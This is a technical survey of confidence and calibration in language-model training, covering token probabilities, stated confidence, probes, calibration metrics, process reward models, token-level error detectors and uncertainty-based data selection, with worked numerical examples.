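# Calibrated confidence signals in language-model training: data selection, active learning and token-level rewards

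## What confidence and calibration mean

A language model writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text and then choosing one. Researchers can use those probabilities, or several other signals, to estimate how likely an answer, a reasoning step or a single word is to be correct. They call this estimate *confidence*. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches actual accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. Developers use confidence to choose training data, to decide which examples to pay annotators to label, and to set rewards.

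Suppose a model writes a biography of Marie Curie that is accurate except that it dates her second Nobel Prize to 1921 instead of 1911. A developer selecting training data can discard the biography, keep all of it, or keep everything but the date. A developer who can pay for fact-checking can send it to an annotator, preferably with the date marked. In reinforcement learning, where the model writes first and then receives a numerical reward, the developer can lower the reward for the entire biography or only for the date. These decisions would be easy for someone who knew that the date was wrong. Confidence is a substitute for that knowledge, and a confidence score that dropped at "1921" and stayed high elsewhere could guide all of these decisions.

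### Token probability and correctness

Models read and write *tokens*, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything before that point. The *token probability* is the figure for the token that actually came next. *Entropy* describes the whole distribution at that position:

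H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

If a year were a single token and the model split its probability evenly between 1911 and 1921, the entropy would be 1 bit. An even split over sixteen years would give 4 bits, and near-certainty would give almost 0. High entropy at a date is a warning sign, but at the start of a sentence it usually means only that there are many good ways to begin.

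The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with length. A text of 400 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, whether or not the text is true. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the usual correction, which is to take the T-th root of the probability of a text with T tokens. This gives 0.9 in the example and makes long and short texts comparable.

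Even after adjusting for length, the figure measures how likely the model was to write those particular words, not how likely the answer is to be correct. One reason these differ is that the same answer can be worded in several ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model may name the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If those strings had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, the model would be giving the answer Paris a probability of 0.95, but no single string would exceed 0.5. They sample 50 responses to a question, reduce each to a short canonical answer, and take the share of the largest group as the confidence. By this measure, models fresh from pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text) were well calibrated when they answered directly,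 but step-by-step reasoning and later training often made calibration worse.

Faulty reasoning can cause the opposite error, giving a wrong answer a high probability. Once a model has written "7 × 8 = 54, so the total is", the next token, "54", has a probability close to 1 because it follows from the preceding text. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, treat this as the basic reason for distinguishing sequence likelihood from confidence.

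Entropy rises both when a question has several valid answers and when the model lacks knowledge. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from the question itself *aleatoric*, and uncertainty that more data could remove *epistemic*. Standard calibration measures do not distinguish between the two, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, although only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect more training data.

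### Four sources of confidence

Token probabilities require the least extra computation of any confidence signal, since the model calculates them anyway. Researchers still have to decide which tokens to count and how to combine their probabilities.

A developer can also prompt the model for its confidence, as a percentage or a label such as "fairly confident". The reply is the model's *stated* (or verbalized) confidence. This works even through commercial interfaces that return no token probabilities, a restriction that *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports for several large providers. However, the replies bunch together. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three recent open models. Fewer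 than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the high values along with right ones.

The confidence a model reports also depends on the format of the prompt. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested three formats on the same questions: a number from 0 to 100, a choice of five labels, and a decision to answer or pass, with +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. There was little agreement between formats on which questions were doubtful, with pairwise rank correlations of 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). In the numerical format, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 26.8% of those questions. Under the answer-or-pass scoring, answering scores higher than passing on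 average whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model with a true confidence of 0.9 should never pass. Still, experiments on models' internal activations in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that stated confidence carries information about answer quality beyond that in the token probabilities.

A hybrid method combines these two sources by asking the model whether its own answer is correct and using the probability of the reply, rather than the reply itself, as the confidence score. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compute p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)) at the first token after the question. Such scores are called P(True) in the literature.

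Agreement among samples can measure confidence without access to the model's internals. The developer draws ten answers to the same question, and if seven of them match, the confidence is 0.7. This takes ten answers to produce one score, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a confidence of 1.0.

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from the model's internal activations. Training one requires labelled examples, but Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that running it takes less compute than generating a single token. A probe learns to predict whatever its labels mark. If they mark right and wrong, it estimates correctness, and some detectors extend this to individual tokens to find the wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues instead trained theirs to predict whether the model's sampled answers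 would disagree with one another.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) made calibration a standard topic in deep learning. Kadavath and colleagues did much the same for language models in 2022, when they had models judge whether their own answers were true. Current calibration measures need only two inputs per answer, a confidence score and whether the answer was right.

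*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. *Discrimination* is a separate property: how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. The *Brier score* is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.

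These measures can disagree completely. For example, two models might each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Model B gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 51 of them right, then gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.7 and gets 19 right.

| | Model A (always 0.7) | Model B (0.9 or 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.12 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.71 |
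| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.198 |

All of Model A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so its ECE is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie. Choosing a tenth of its answers by confidence is therefore the same as choosing a tenth at random. Model B is overconfident in both of its bins, and its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.225 = 0.12. But of the 2,100 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it orders 1,071 correctly and ties on 858, so its AUROC is 0.71. Model B is much better for filtering data, even though it would rank last by ECE alone.

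Real models show B's pattern too. Xie and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on seven benchmarks and found an average AUROC of 0.806 and an ECE of 0.163. On TriviaQA, the model's confidence ranked its answers well (AUROC 0.829) but differed from its accuracy by 0.255 on average.

The Brier score responds to both properties, and it has a feature that matters a great deal once confidence enters a reward. Let p be the true probability that an answer is right and c the confidence the model reports. With probability p the loss is (1 − c)², and with probability 1 − p it is c². The expected loss is therefore

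p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = c² − 2pc + p = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report. The squared term is zero at c = p and positive everywhere else, so the true probability is the single best report. A scoring formula with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. Many natural-looking formulas lack it. For example, when p = 0.7, the expected absolute error |c − y| is 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a report of 1, so training to minimize it would reward exaggerated confidence.

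In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score equals reliability (squared calibration error) minus resolution (how far accuracy in the bins departs from overall accuracy) plus a constant that depends only on the difficulty of the questions. For model B, this is 0.022 − 0.034 + 0.210. Ghosh and colleagues applied the split to three kinds of confidence on 842 questions, each after a correction fitted on labelled data.

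| Source | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.0366 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Probe | 0.0500 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.0704 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE but half the resolution that agreement has, because it stays close to the average accuracy, much as model A does. The models tested were small ones from the older Qwen2.5 family, with at most 7 billion parameters, and the ranking may well change with the model. Yang and colleagues compared stated confidence with probes on seven datasets. The probes had lower Brier scores on all seven for Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, but stated confidence had the lower score on five for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of measurement protocol can also reverse whether stated confidence or token probability looks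 better, even for identical answers.

### A test of token probabilities

In August 2026, Ma and colleagues tested how well token probabilities, which a model already computes as it generates text, work as a confidence signal. Five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters answered word problems from three datasets: GSM8K (1,319 test questions), SVAMP (300) and the harder GSMHard (400). The team computed six confidence scores for every response. Four use the token probabilities from the original generation, taking either the arithmetic or the geometric mean over either the whole response or only the final answer. The fifth is P(True). For the sixth, the team kept the response fixed, repeatedly disabled random parts of the network (a technique called Monte Carlo dropout), and measured how much the predictions for the answer tokens shifted.

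The answer tokens alone were nearly useless as a measure of confidence. For Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, their ECE was 0.042 on GSM8K, 0.190 on GSMHard and 0.028 on SVAMP, exactly the model's error rate on each dataset. This happens when every answer, right or wrong, has a confidence of about 1. Averaging over the whole response gave a lower ECE in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, it was 0.053, compared with 0.166 for the answer tokens. The geometric mean over the whole response beat both answer-only scores in 13 of the 15 combinations. The team attributes the gain to small differences that add up: as a response goes on, the running average of token probability tends to rise if the final answer will be correct and fall if it will be wrong.

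Much of this is lost on harder problems. Llama-3.1-8B solved 35% of GSMHard, and the whole-response average was off by 0.457. Dropout did best on GSMHard for all five models, with an ECE between 0.028 and 0.188, but it needed about five extra passes per response, and the dropout rate had to be tuned separately for each model and dataset.

The very low ECE values also need careful interpretation. Assigning every one of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K answers a confidence of 0.958, the model's average accuracy, would give a Brier score of 0.958 × 0.042 = 0.040. The whole-response average scored 0.039, so it barely improved on that constant despite its ECE of 0.006. When errors are this rare, even a decent ranking lowers the Brier score only slightly, and the study reports no AUROC, which would show how good the ranking is. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, the whole-response average scored 0.131 and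 the constant 0.145, a real but modest improvement.

*Isotonic regression* can correct poor calibration. It uses labelled answers to fit a curve from raw score to observed accuracy, with the constraint that the curve never falls. It cut the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B's answer tokens on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064, and 50 labelled examples were enough for large improvements. The curve transfers poorly between datasets, however. Applying the one fitted on GSMHard to GSM8K raised the same model's ECE from 0.166 to 0.355. And because the curve never falls, it cannot fix a poor ranking by moving a wrong answer from above a right one to below it.

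### What each use requires

A developer who plans to drop the worst tenth of a dataset, or to send the 500 most doubtful answers to annotators, only needs the scores to rank examples correctly, so discrimination is enough. If every score is 0.2 too high, the same 500 answers are selected. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that miscalibrated confidence leads data filtering and active learning (choosing which examples to have labelled) to select the wrong examples. That is somewhat too strong as a general rule, but it holds if scores are too high on history questions and not on arithmetic, since the combined list is then out of order.

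A threshold such as "keep everything above 0.8" is also meaningful only if 0.8 corresponds to a known error rate. Budgeting for corrections requires calibration too. A manager with 1,000 answers at a confidence of 0.9 will plan for 100 corrections, but will face 250 if the true accuracy is 75%.

Deciding how much computation to use on a question requires confidence in the question rather than confidence in one particular answer. Yang and colleagues define this as the chance that a fresh attempt by the same model would succeed. If that chance is p, a second attempt raises the probability of at least one success by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and less than 0.05 when p is 0.05. A score that inflates 0.05 to 0.5 therefore directs extra attempts to questions where they rarely help. Ideally, the model's confidence is estimated before it starts on an answer, but the estimate can be least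 informative at that point. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.500 before it tried to solve them and 0.791 afterwards.

Rewards need to be calibrated because their size, not just their rank, affects the training update. How it does so depends on the training method.

### The training methods

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model on example answers and raises the probability of each token in them. The loss is −Σ log p(token), so a token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 and one with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6. If the Curie biography is among the examples, SFT raises the probability of "1921", and the training signal is strongest at that token if the model gave the date a low probability.

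*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each answer, r is the probability the model gives it divided by the probability a frozen reference copy gives it. DPO minimises −log σ(β log(r_preferred / r_rejected)), where the sigmoid function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1 and β scales the log ratio. This raises r_preferred relative to r_rejected, but the loss does not tie either answer's probability to its chance of being correct.

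In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model in training, now called the *policy*, writes its own answers, and a program marks each one right or wrong, typically with a reward of 1 or 0. The method suits mathematics and code, but it can't be applied directly to a biography unless someone supplies the facts to check against. Developers often combine all of these methods. For example, *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the open Tülu 3 recipe as SFT, then DPO, then RLVR.

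*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is a common algorithm for the RLVR stage. For each question the policy writes a group of answers, and GRPO converts each reward R into an *advantage*, the number that decides how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer:

advantage = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the policy writes 8 answers and 2 are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, in the version of the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only 1 of the 8 were right, it would get +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all 8 were right, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question. Subtracting the mean and dividing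 by the standard deviation also cancels any uniform shift or scaling of the rewards within a group. A confidence reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer therefore leaves the advantages unchanged, but one that is too high only for the wrong answers distorts them.

Standard GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of an answer, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If a fact-checker passed only 2 of 8 biographies of Curie, the one with the false date would get an advantage of −0.58 on "1921" and on every accurate word around it.

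## How errors are located token by token

To lower the reward on "1921" without changing it for the rest of the Curie biography, a developer needs a separate score for each part of the answer. Token probabilities provide one, but a fluent error can have a high probability. The alternative is a *correctness estimate*, a confidence score from a classifier trained on examples labelled right or wrong. Getting the labels is the hard part, because someone has to mark the errors in thousands of answers.

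### Step labels from sampling

Researchers first scored the steps of mathematical solutions. A *process reward model* (PRM) reads a problem and a partial solution and gives the latest step a score between 0 and 1. Early PRMs learned from human labels, such as those in OpenAI's PRM800K dataset. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with sampling. They took each solution up to a given step, had a second model (the completer) finish it 8 times, and compared the final answers with the known one. If 6 of the 8 are right, the step's *soft* label is 0.75. Its *hard* label is 1, because at least one continuation succeeded. The PRM then minimizes

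−Σ [y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)],

where y is the label and r the score. This loss is a proper scoring rule, so with soft labels the best score is the true chance p that the completer succeeds from that point. With hard labels the best score is the chance that at least one of 8 continuations succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)⁸. For p = 0.2 that is 0.83. Two PRMs trained on the same samples can therefore rank steps identically and still output very different numbers.

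Sampling takes a lot of computation. Math-Shepherd covers about 440,000 solutions, and if each had six steps, labelling them with eight continuations per step would take about 21 million continuations. Math-Shepherd still puts the cost well below that of human annotation. Eight continuations also give only a rough estimate. When p is 0.75, the soft label has a standard deviation of 0.15.

To check the labels, the team annotated 160 steps by hand. With 4 continuations per step, hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. More continuations made the hard labels worse, since each extra attempt is another chance to reach the right answer from a wrong step, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones.

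### A correct step or a likely success

Sampling measures how often the completer succeeds after a step, not whether the step is correct. The completer may repair a mistake or reach the right answer through bad reasoning. It may also fail after a correct step because the rest of the problem is hard. To test how much this matters, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, labelled the same 860,000 responses in two ways, by sampling and by asking a large model to judge each step. They trained a PRM on each set of labels and a third on PRM800K, then tested all three on ProcessBench, where a PRM has to find the first wrong step or judge that every step is correct.

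| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 |

F1 here combines the success rate on faulty solutions with the success rate on correct ones. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the benchmark, the PRM trained on sampled labels found the first error in only 12% of faulty solutions and wrongly flagged 46% of correct ones. One would expect these false alarms if completers often failed on hard problems and so labeled good steps 0.

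Yet the same PRM chose among eight complete answers slightly better than the other two, averaging 65.9% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for the judge labels and 64.9% for the human ones. Sampled labels predict whether the final result is right, which is what matters when choosing an answer.

Zhang and colleagues improved the labels by keeping only the responses where the judge and the sampling agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. After filtering, hard labels clearly outperformed soft ones. A correct step early in a difficult problem should be labelled 1 if the aim is to find errors, but perhaps 0.3 if the aim is to predict success.

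### Calibrating process reward models

Comparing a predicted probability of success with the share of continuations that succeed shows how well calibrated the prediction is. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for a leading open process reward model on solutions from six models. The reward model's expected calibration error ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500 and from 0.24 to 0.51 on harder competition problems (AIME), mostly because its scores were too high.

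One reason is that the chance of success depends on which model is writing, and the PRM does not have that information. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error in two:

score − q_new = (score − q_old) + (q_old − q_new).

Here q_old is the chance of success for the model that produced the training labels, and q_new is the chance for the model now in use. The first term is the PRM's own error, and the second comes from the change of model. If a strong completer produced the labels and a weak model writes the solutions, the second term is positive and the scores are too high. In reinforcement learning, the second term can turn negative because the policy improves while the PRM stays the same.

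Park and colleagues correct the scores with *quantile regression*. They measure a particular model's success rate when it continues from many partial solutions to 500 problems, then retrain the PRM's output layer to predict several quantiles of that rate, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. For the 10th percentile, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. The true rate should exceed the resulting cautious estimate about 90% of the time.

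On AIME, this cut the calibration error for one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 0.508 to 0.069. The drop from 0.236 to 0.004 for Llama-3.2-1B is less impressive because that model solves 0.4% of the problems, so a constant score near zero would also be well calibrated. Simpler corrections such as isotonic regression did worse, especially on AIME. They apply the same curve to every score, whatever the question.

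The correction matters when a developer uses the score to decide how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one success takes log(0.01) / log(1 − p) attempts, rounded up, which is 7 when p is 0.5 and 90 when p is 0.05. Under this rule, Llama-3.2-1B with uncalibrated scores made about one attempt per MATH500 question and reached 22.8% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a fixed 64 attempts. With the cautious calibrated scores, it reached 46.2% using 64% as many attempts as the fixed budget.

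Newer methods refine the idea. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, use conditional optimal transport, which ensures that the predicted 10th percentile never exceeds the 50th. They report better calibration than quantile regression for PRMs that already rank solutions well. The PRM in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) also outputs how reliable its estimate is, and its training treats 6 successes in 8 attempts as weaker evidence than 60 in 80. Qiao and colleagues average several PRMs, giving more weight first to those that fit held-out labels and then to those that give lower scores. Favoring lower scores helps only if the model in use is weaker than the one used to produce the labels.

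### Probes for false names and dates

A step is too large a unit for the Curie biography because the false date may share a sentence with several true facts. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (September 2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to score individual tokens. They had language models write long, detailed answers to thousands of factual prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, picked out entities such as names, dates and citations and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The team counted the last two as errors.

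The probe computes p = σ(w · h + b) for each token, where h is the model's internal activation vector about 95% of the way through its layers, and w and b are learned. It runs as the model generates text and adds almost no computation.

The training loss has two parts. The first treats every token in a false entity as wrong and gives tokens inside entities ten times the weight of other text. The second uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity, which should score high if the entity is false and low if it is true. Training moves gradually from the first part to the second. This helps with a span such as "born in 2002", where perhaps only the last digits are wrong, because the probe can give those digits a high score without flagging "born in".

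The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B. *Semantic entropy*, one of the baselines, samples several responses, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out the responses are across the groups. The LoRA version of the probe also trains small additions to the language model's weights. AUC is the same measure as AUROC.

| Method | AUC, long answers | Errors found at a 10% false-alarm rate, long answers | AUC, short answers |
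|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy (adapted for long text) | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

The probes' advantage is less consistent on short answers. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy had an AUC of 0.94 on trivia questions and the linear probe 0.92. Trivia answers are much easier to label than long ones, but probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, however many examples they had. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on trivia than probes trained on trivia. Developers who want to check long answers therefore need labels for long answers, but they can reuse those labels across models, because LoRA probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC on text from a different model.

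A more flexible classifier may help a little. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and reported that AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.95 on long answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The share of errors found at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 69% to 70%. The paper's accuracy figures match its AUC figures to four decimal places, which suggests a mistake in the table.

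### Token labels from several critics

Web search is little help in finding algebra mistakes. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenHD, which instead uses four language models as critics to quote the faulty parts of a solution. Only 64% of the quotations match the original text exactly, so another model repairs them, which raises the figure to 98%. Each critic reviews a solution several times, and its score for a token is the share of those reviews that marked the token.

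The team then combines the critics' marks, learning a weight for each critic because a simple average would let weak critics dilute strong ones. The learned weights minimize the squared difference between the combined labels and reference labels by GPT-5 and o3 on a small validation set. For example, if two critics have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and they mark the "54" in "7 × 8 = 54" in 75% and 25% of their reviews, the token's label is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6.

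Learned weights raised the F1 of the labels from 60.2 to 78.2 with all four critics. With only GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, F1 was 78.8, so the other two critics did not improve label quality by this measure.

Most tokens are right even in a wrong solution, and a detector could achieve a low loss by flagging almost nothing. TokenHD therefore uses the loss

−[u · a log s + v · (1 − a) log(1 − s)],

where a is the label, s is the detector's score, u is the share of tokens labelled right and v is the share labelled wrong. If 2% of tokens are wrong, u is 0.98 and v is 0.02, so missing an error costs 49 times as much as a false alarm of the same size.

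The detectors are Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On solutions with errors, the team measures token F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that are flagged. On fully correct solutions, it measures the percentage of tokens left unflagged. These are the results on Math-500:

| Model | Token F1, solutions with errors | Tokens left unflagged, correct solutions |
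|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B before training | 9.86 | 98.94% |
| TokenHD-0.6B | 63.64 | 94.83% |
| TokenHD-8B | 64.55 | 98.71% |
| QwQ-32B (a critic) | 55.05 | 99.78% |
| o4-mini (a critic) | 71.39 | 99.93% |

The smallest detector finds errors better than QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about fifty times its size, but raises many more false alarms. In a correct solution of 400 tokens, it would flag about 21 tokens, compared with about 1 for QwQ-32B. The 8B detector would flag about 5, so it is a much better choice than the smallest detector if most solutions are correct.

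TokenHD-8B also beat a 72-billion-parameter PRM by 30 to 57 points. The comparison favours TokenHD because the team gave each token the PRM's score for its whole step. A PRM that correctly identified a faulty 40-token step would lose most of its precision if only two of those tokens were wrong.

The detector's performance depends on which model wrote the solution. It was trained only on solutions from GPT-4o-mini, and the 8B version's F1 fell to 41.4 on Math-500 solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding Gemini solutions and code from both models to the training data raised it only to 42.5. The same additions helped more with a new subject, raising F1 on one set of programming problems from 49.4 to 73.6.

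### What the labels leave unclear

It is not always clear which token is wrong. Suppose a biography states that Curie won her second Nobel Prize in physics in 1911. Her physics prize was her first, in 1903, and the 1911 prize was for chemistry, so the sentence mixes details of two real prizes. Changing "physics" to "chemistry" would correct it, but so would changing "second" to "first" and "1911" to "1903". Obeso and colleagues found that their grader often marked the whole phrase in cases like this. A detector trained on those labels can learn that something in the phrase is wrong without learning what to change.

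Other mistakes become visible only later. A solution may set up the wrong equation and solve it correctly, and the first obvious sign of trouble is then an impossible answer. Sampling can reveal the bad equation, since few continuations from it reach the right answer, but a critic may mark the impossible answer instead. A correct calculation that uses an earlier wrong number also has no obvious label. Zhang and colleagues avoid the question by removing every step after the first one labelled wrong.

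TokenHD discards solutions that have a wrong final answer but no marked error, and those where no token's combined score reaches 0.5. This removes noise, but also the errors that critics find hardest to locate. The test set has a similar gap, because it contains only solutions with marked errors and solutions that are entirely correct. The F1 scores may therefore overstate how well the detector would do on everything a policy writes.

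Graders also make mistakes. A human annotator agreed with Obeso and colleagues' grader on 84% of 50 entities. In a separate test on passages with planted errors, the grader caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 entities were false, it would flag about 81 false entities and 142 true ones, so nearly two thirds of its flags would be wrong. Counting "insufficient information" as an error probably adds more false flags on true facts that are hard to find online. TokenHD's reference labels are also uncertain. GPT-5's annotations had an F1 of only 86.7 on Math-500 when compared with the combined labels, which GPT-5 had helped to produce.

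### Calibrating token scores afterwards

A high AUC does not show that scores are calibrated, and neither does a high F1, which depends only on which scores exceed a threshold. TokenHD's loss in fact pushes scores away from true probabilities. For a token with a chance a of being wrong, the score that minimizes the loss is

s = ua / (ua + v(1 − a)).

With u = 0.98 and v = 0.02, a token with a 10% chance of being wrong should score 0.84, and any token with more than a 2% chance should exceed the 0.5 threshold. This may explain some of the false alarms. If every solution used these values, the scores would still rank tokens by their chance of being wrong, and dividing s / (1 − s) by 49 would give the odds of an error. But the formula sets u and v separately for each solution, so no single correction works for all of them.

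Noisy labels also distort the scores. If a probe perfectly matched the Obeso grader, its average score for a group of entities with a true error rate of 10% would be 0.806 × 0.10 + 0.158 × 0.90 = 0.22.

*Histogram binning* can correct both problems after training. A developer sets aside some answers, has people check the entities in them, and groups the entities by score. If 60 of the 200 entities with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 are false, every later score in that range becomes 0.30. For Obeso and colleagues' probes, the developer should correct the highest score in each entity, because the later stage of training fits that score to the label. The developer should then measure the calibration error on different answers, because entities from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. A correction fitted to one kind of question or one model can fail on another, a weakness that Park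 and colleagues also found in PRMs.

A developer who only needs a confidence threshold with a known error rate can use *conformal* methods, which set the threshold from past results. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, rank a model's answers to a set of calibration questions by confidence and keep those above a threshold. If 500 of 1,000 answers pass and 280 of them are correct, the method guarantees that a new answer above the threshold has about a 56% chance of being correct. The guarantee covers whole answers rather than tokens, and assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions and that the model stays the same. During reinforcement learning the model changes with every update, so the developer would have to keep checking new answers and resetting the threshold.

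## The case for choosing training data by uncertainty

Developers use confidence to choose training data in two opposite ways. Some keep examples the model is confident about, because those are more likely to be correct. Others keep examples it is unsure about, because it has little left to learn from the rest. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo et al., 2026) surveys methods of both kinds. ProFit trains only on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, while another method trains only on the tokens with the highest loss. FLOW gives extra weight to easy examples, and BFT to hard ones.

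Much of the disagreement stems from differences in who supplies the labels. Wrong labels are the main danger when a model labels its own data, and confidence helps to avoid them. If a program or an expert has already checked the answers, the main danger is spending computation on material the model already knows.

### Keeping what the model is confident about

Suppose a developer has no answer key and fine-tunes a model on its own most confident answers. Model B in the earlier calibration example got 70 of 100 questions right. It gave 60 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 51 of those were right. Keeping only those 60 answers raises the share of correct labels from 70% to 85%.

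The 9 wrong answers that remain are the model's most confident errors, and fine-tuning makes them even more probable, a problem called *confirmation bias*. If a model writes "1921" in nine of ten biographies of Marie Curie, filtering by agreement keeps the nine false dates and drops the only correct one. The correct answers in the filtered set also teach the model fairly little. SFT raises the logit of each training token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token at 0.95 gets about a twentieth of the increase that a token at 0.01 gets.

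Examples with low uncertainty can be good training data even when the model being trained didn't write the answers. In *InstructDiff* (2026), Su, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 of 10,000 mathematics examples. Choosing the examples with the lowest average entropy gave an average score of 29.8 on five benchmarks, compared with 21.6 for those with the highest and 27.1 for training on all 10,000. This may be because a small model learns more easily from solutions close to what it would write itself. Yu and colleagues' survey includes a method based on this idea, which picks the teacher's solution to which the student model assigns the highest probability.

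### Questions of middling difficulty

In RLVR a program marks every answer, so wrong labels are less of a worry. The most useful questions are then the ones the policy sometimes gets right, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that is all right or all wrong. If each of G answers is right with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

For groups of 8 answers, this gives:

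| Success rate p | Chance of a mixed group | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.25 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 83% | 0.16 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 34% | 0.048 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 8% | 0.010 |

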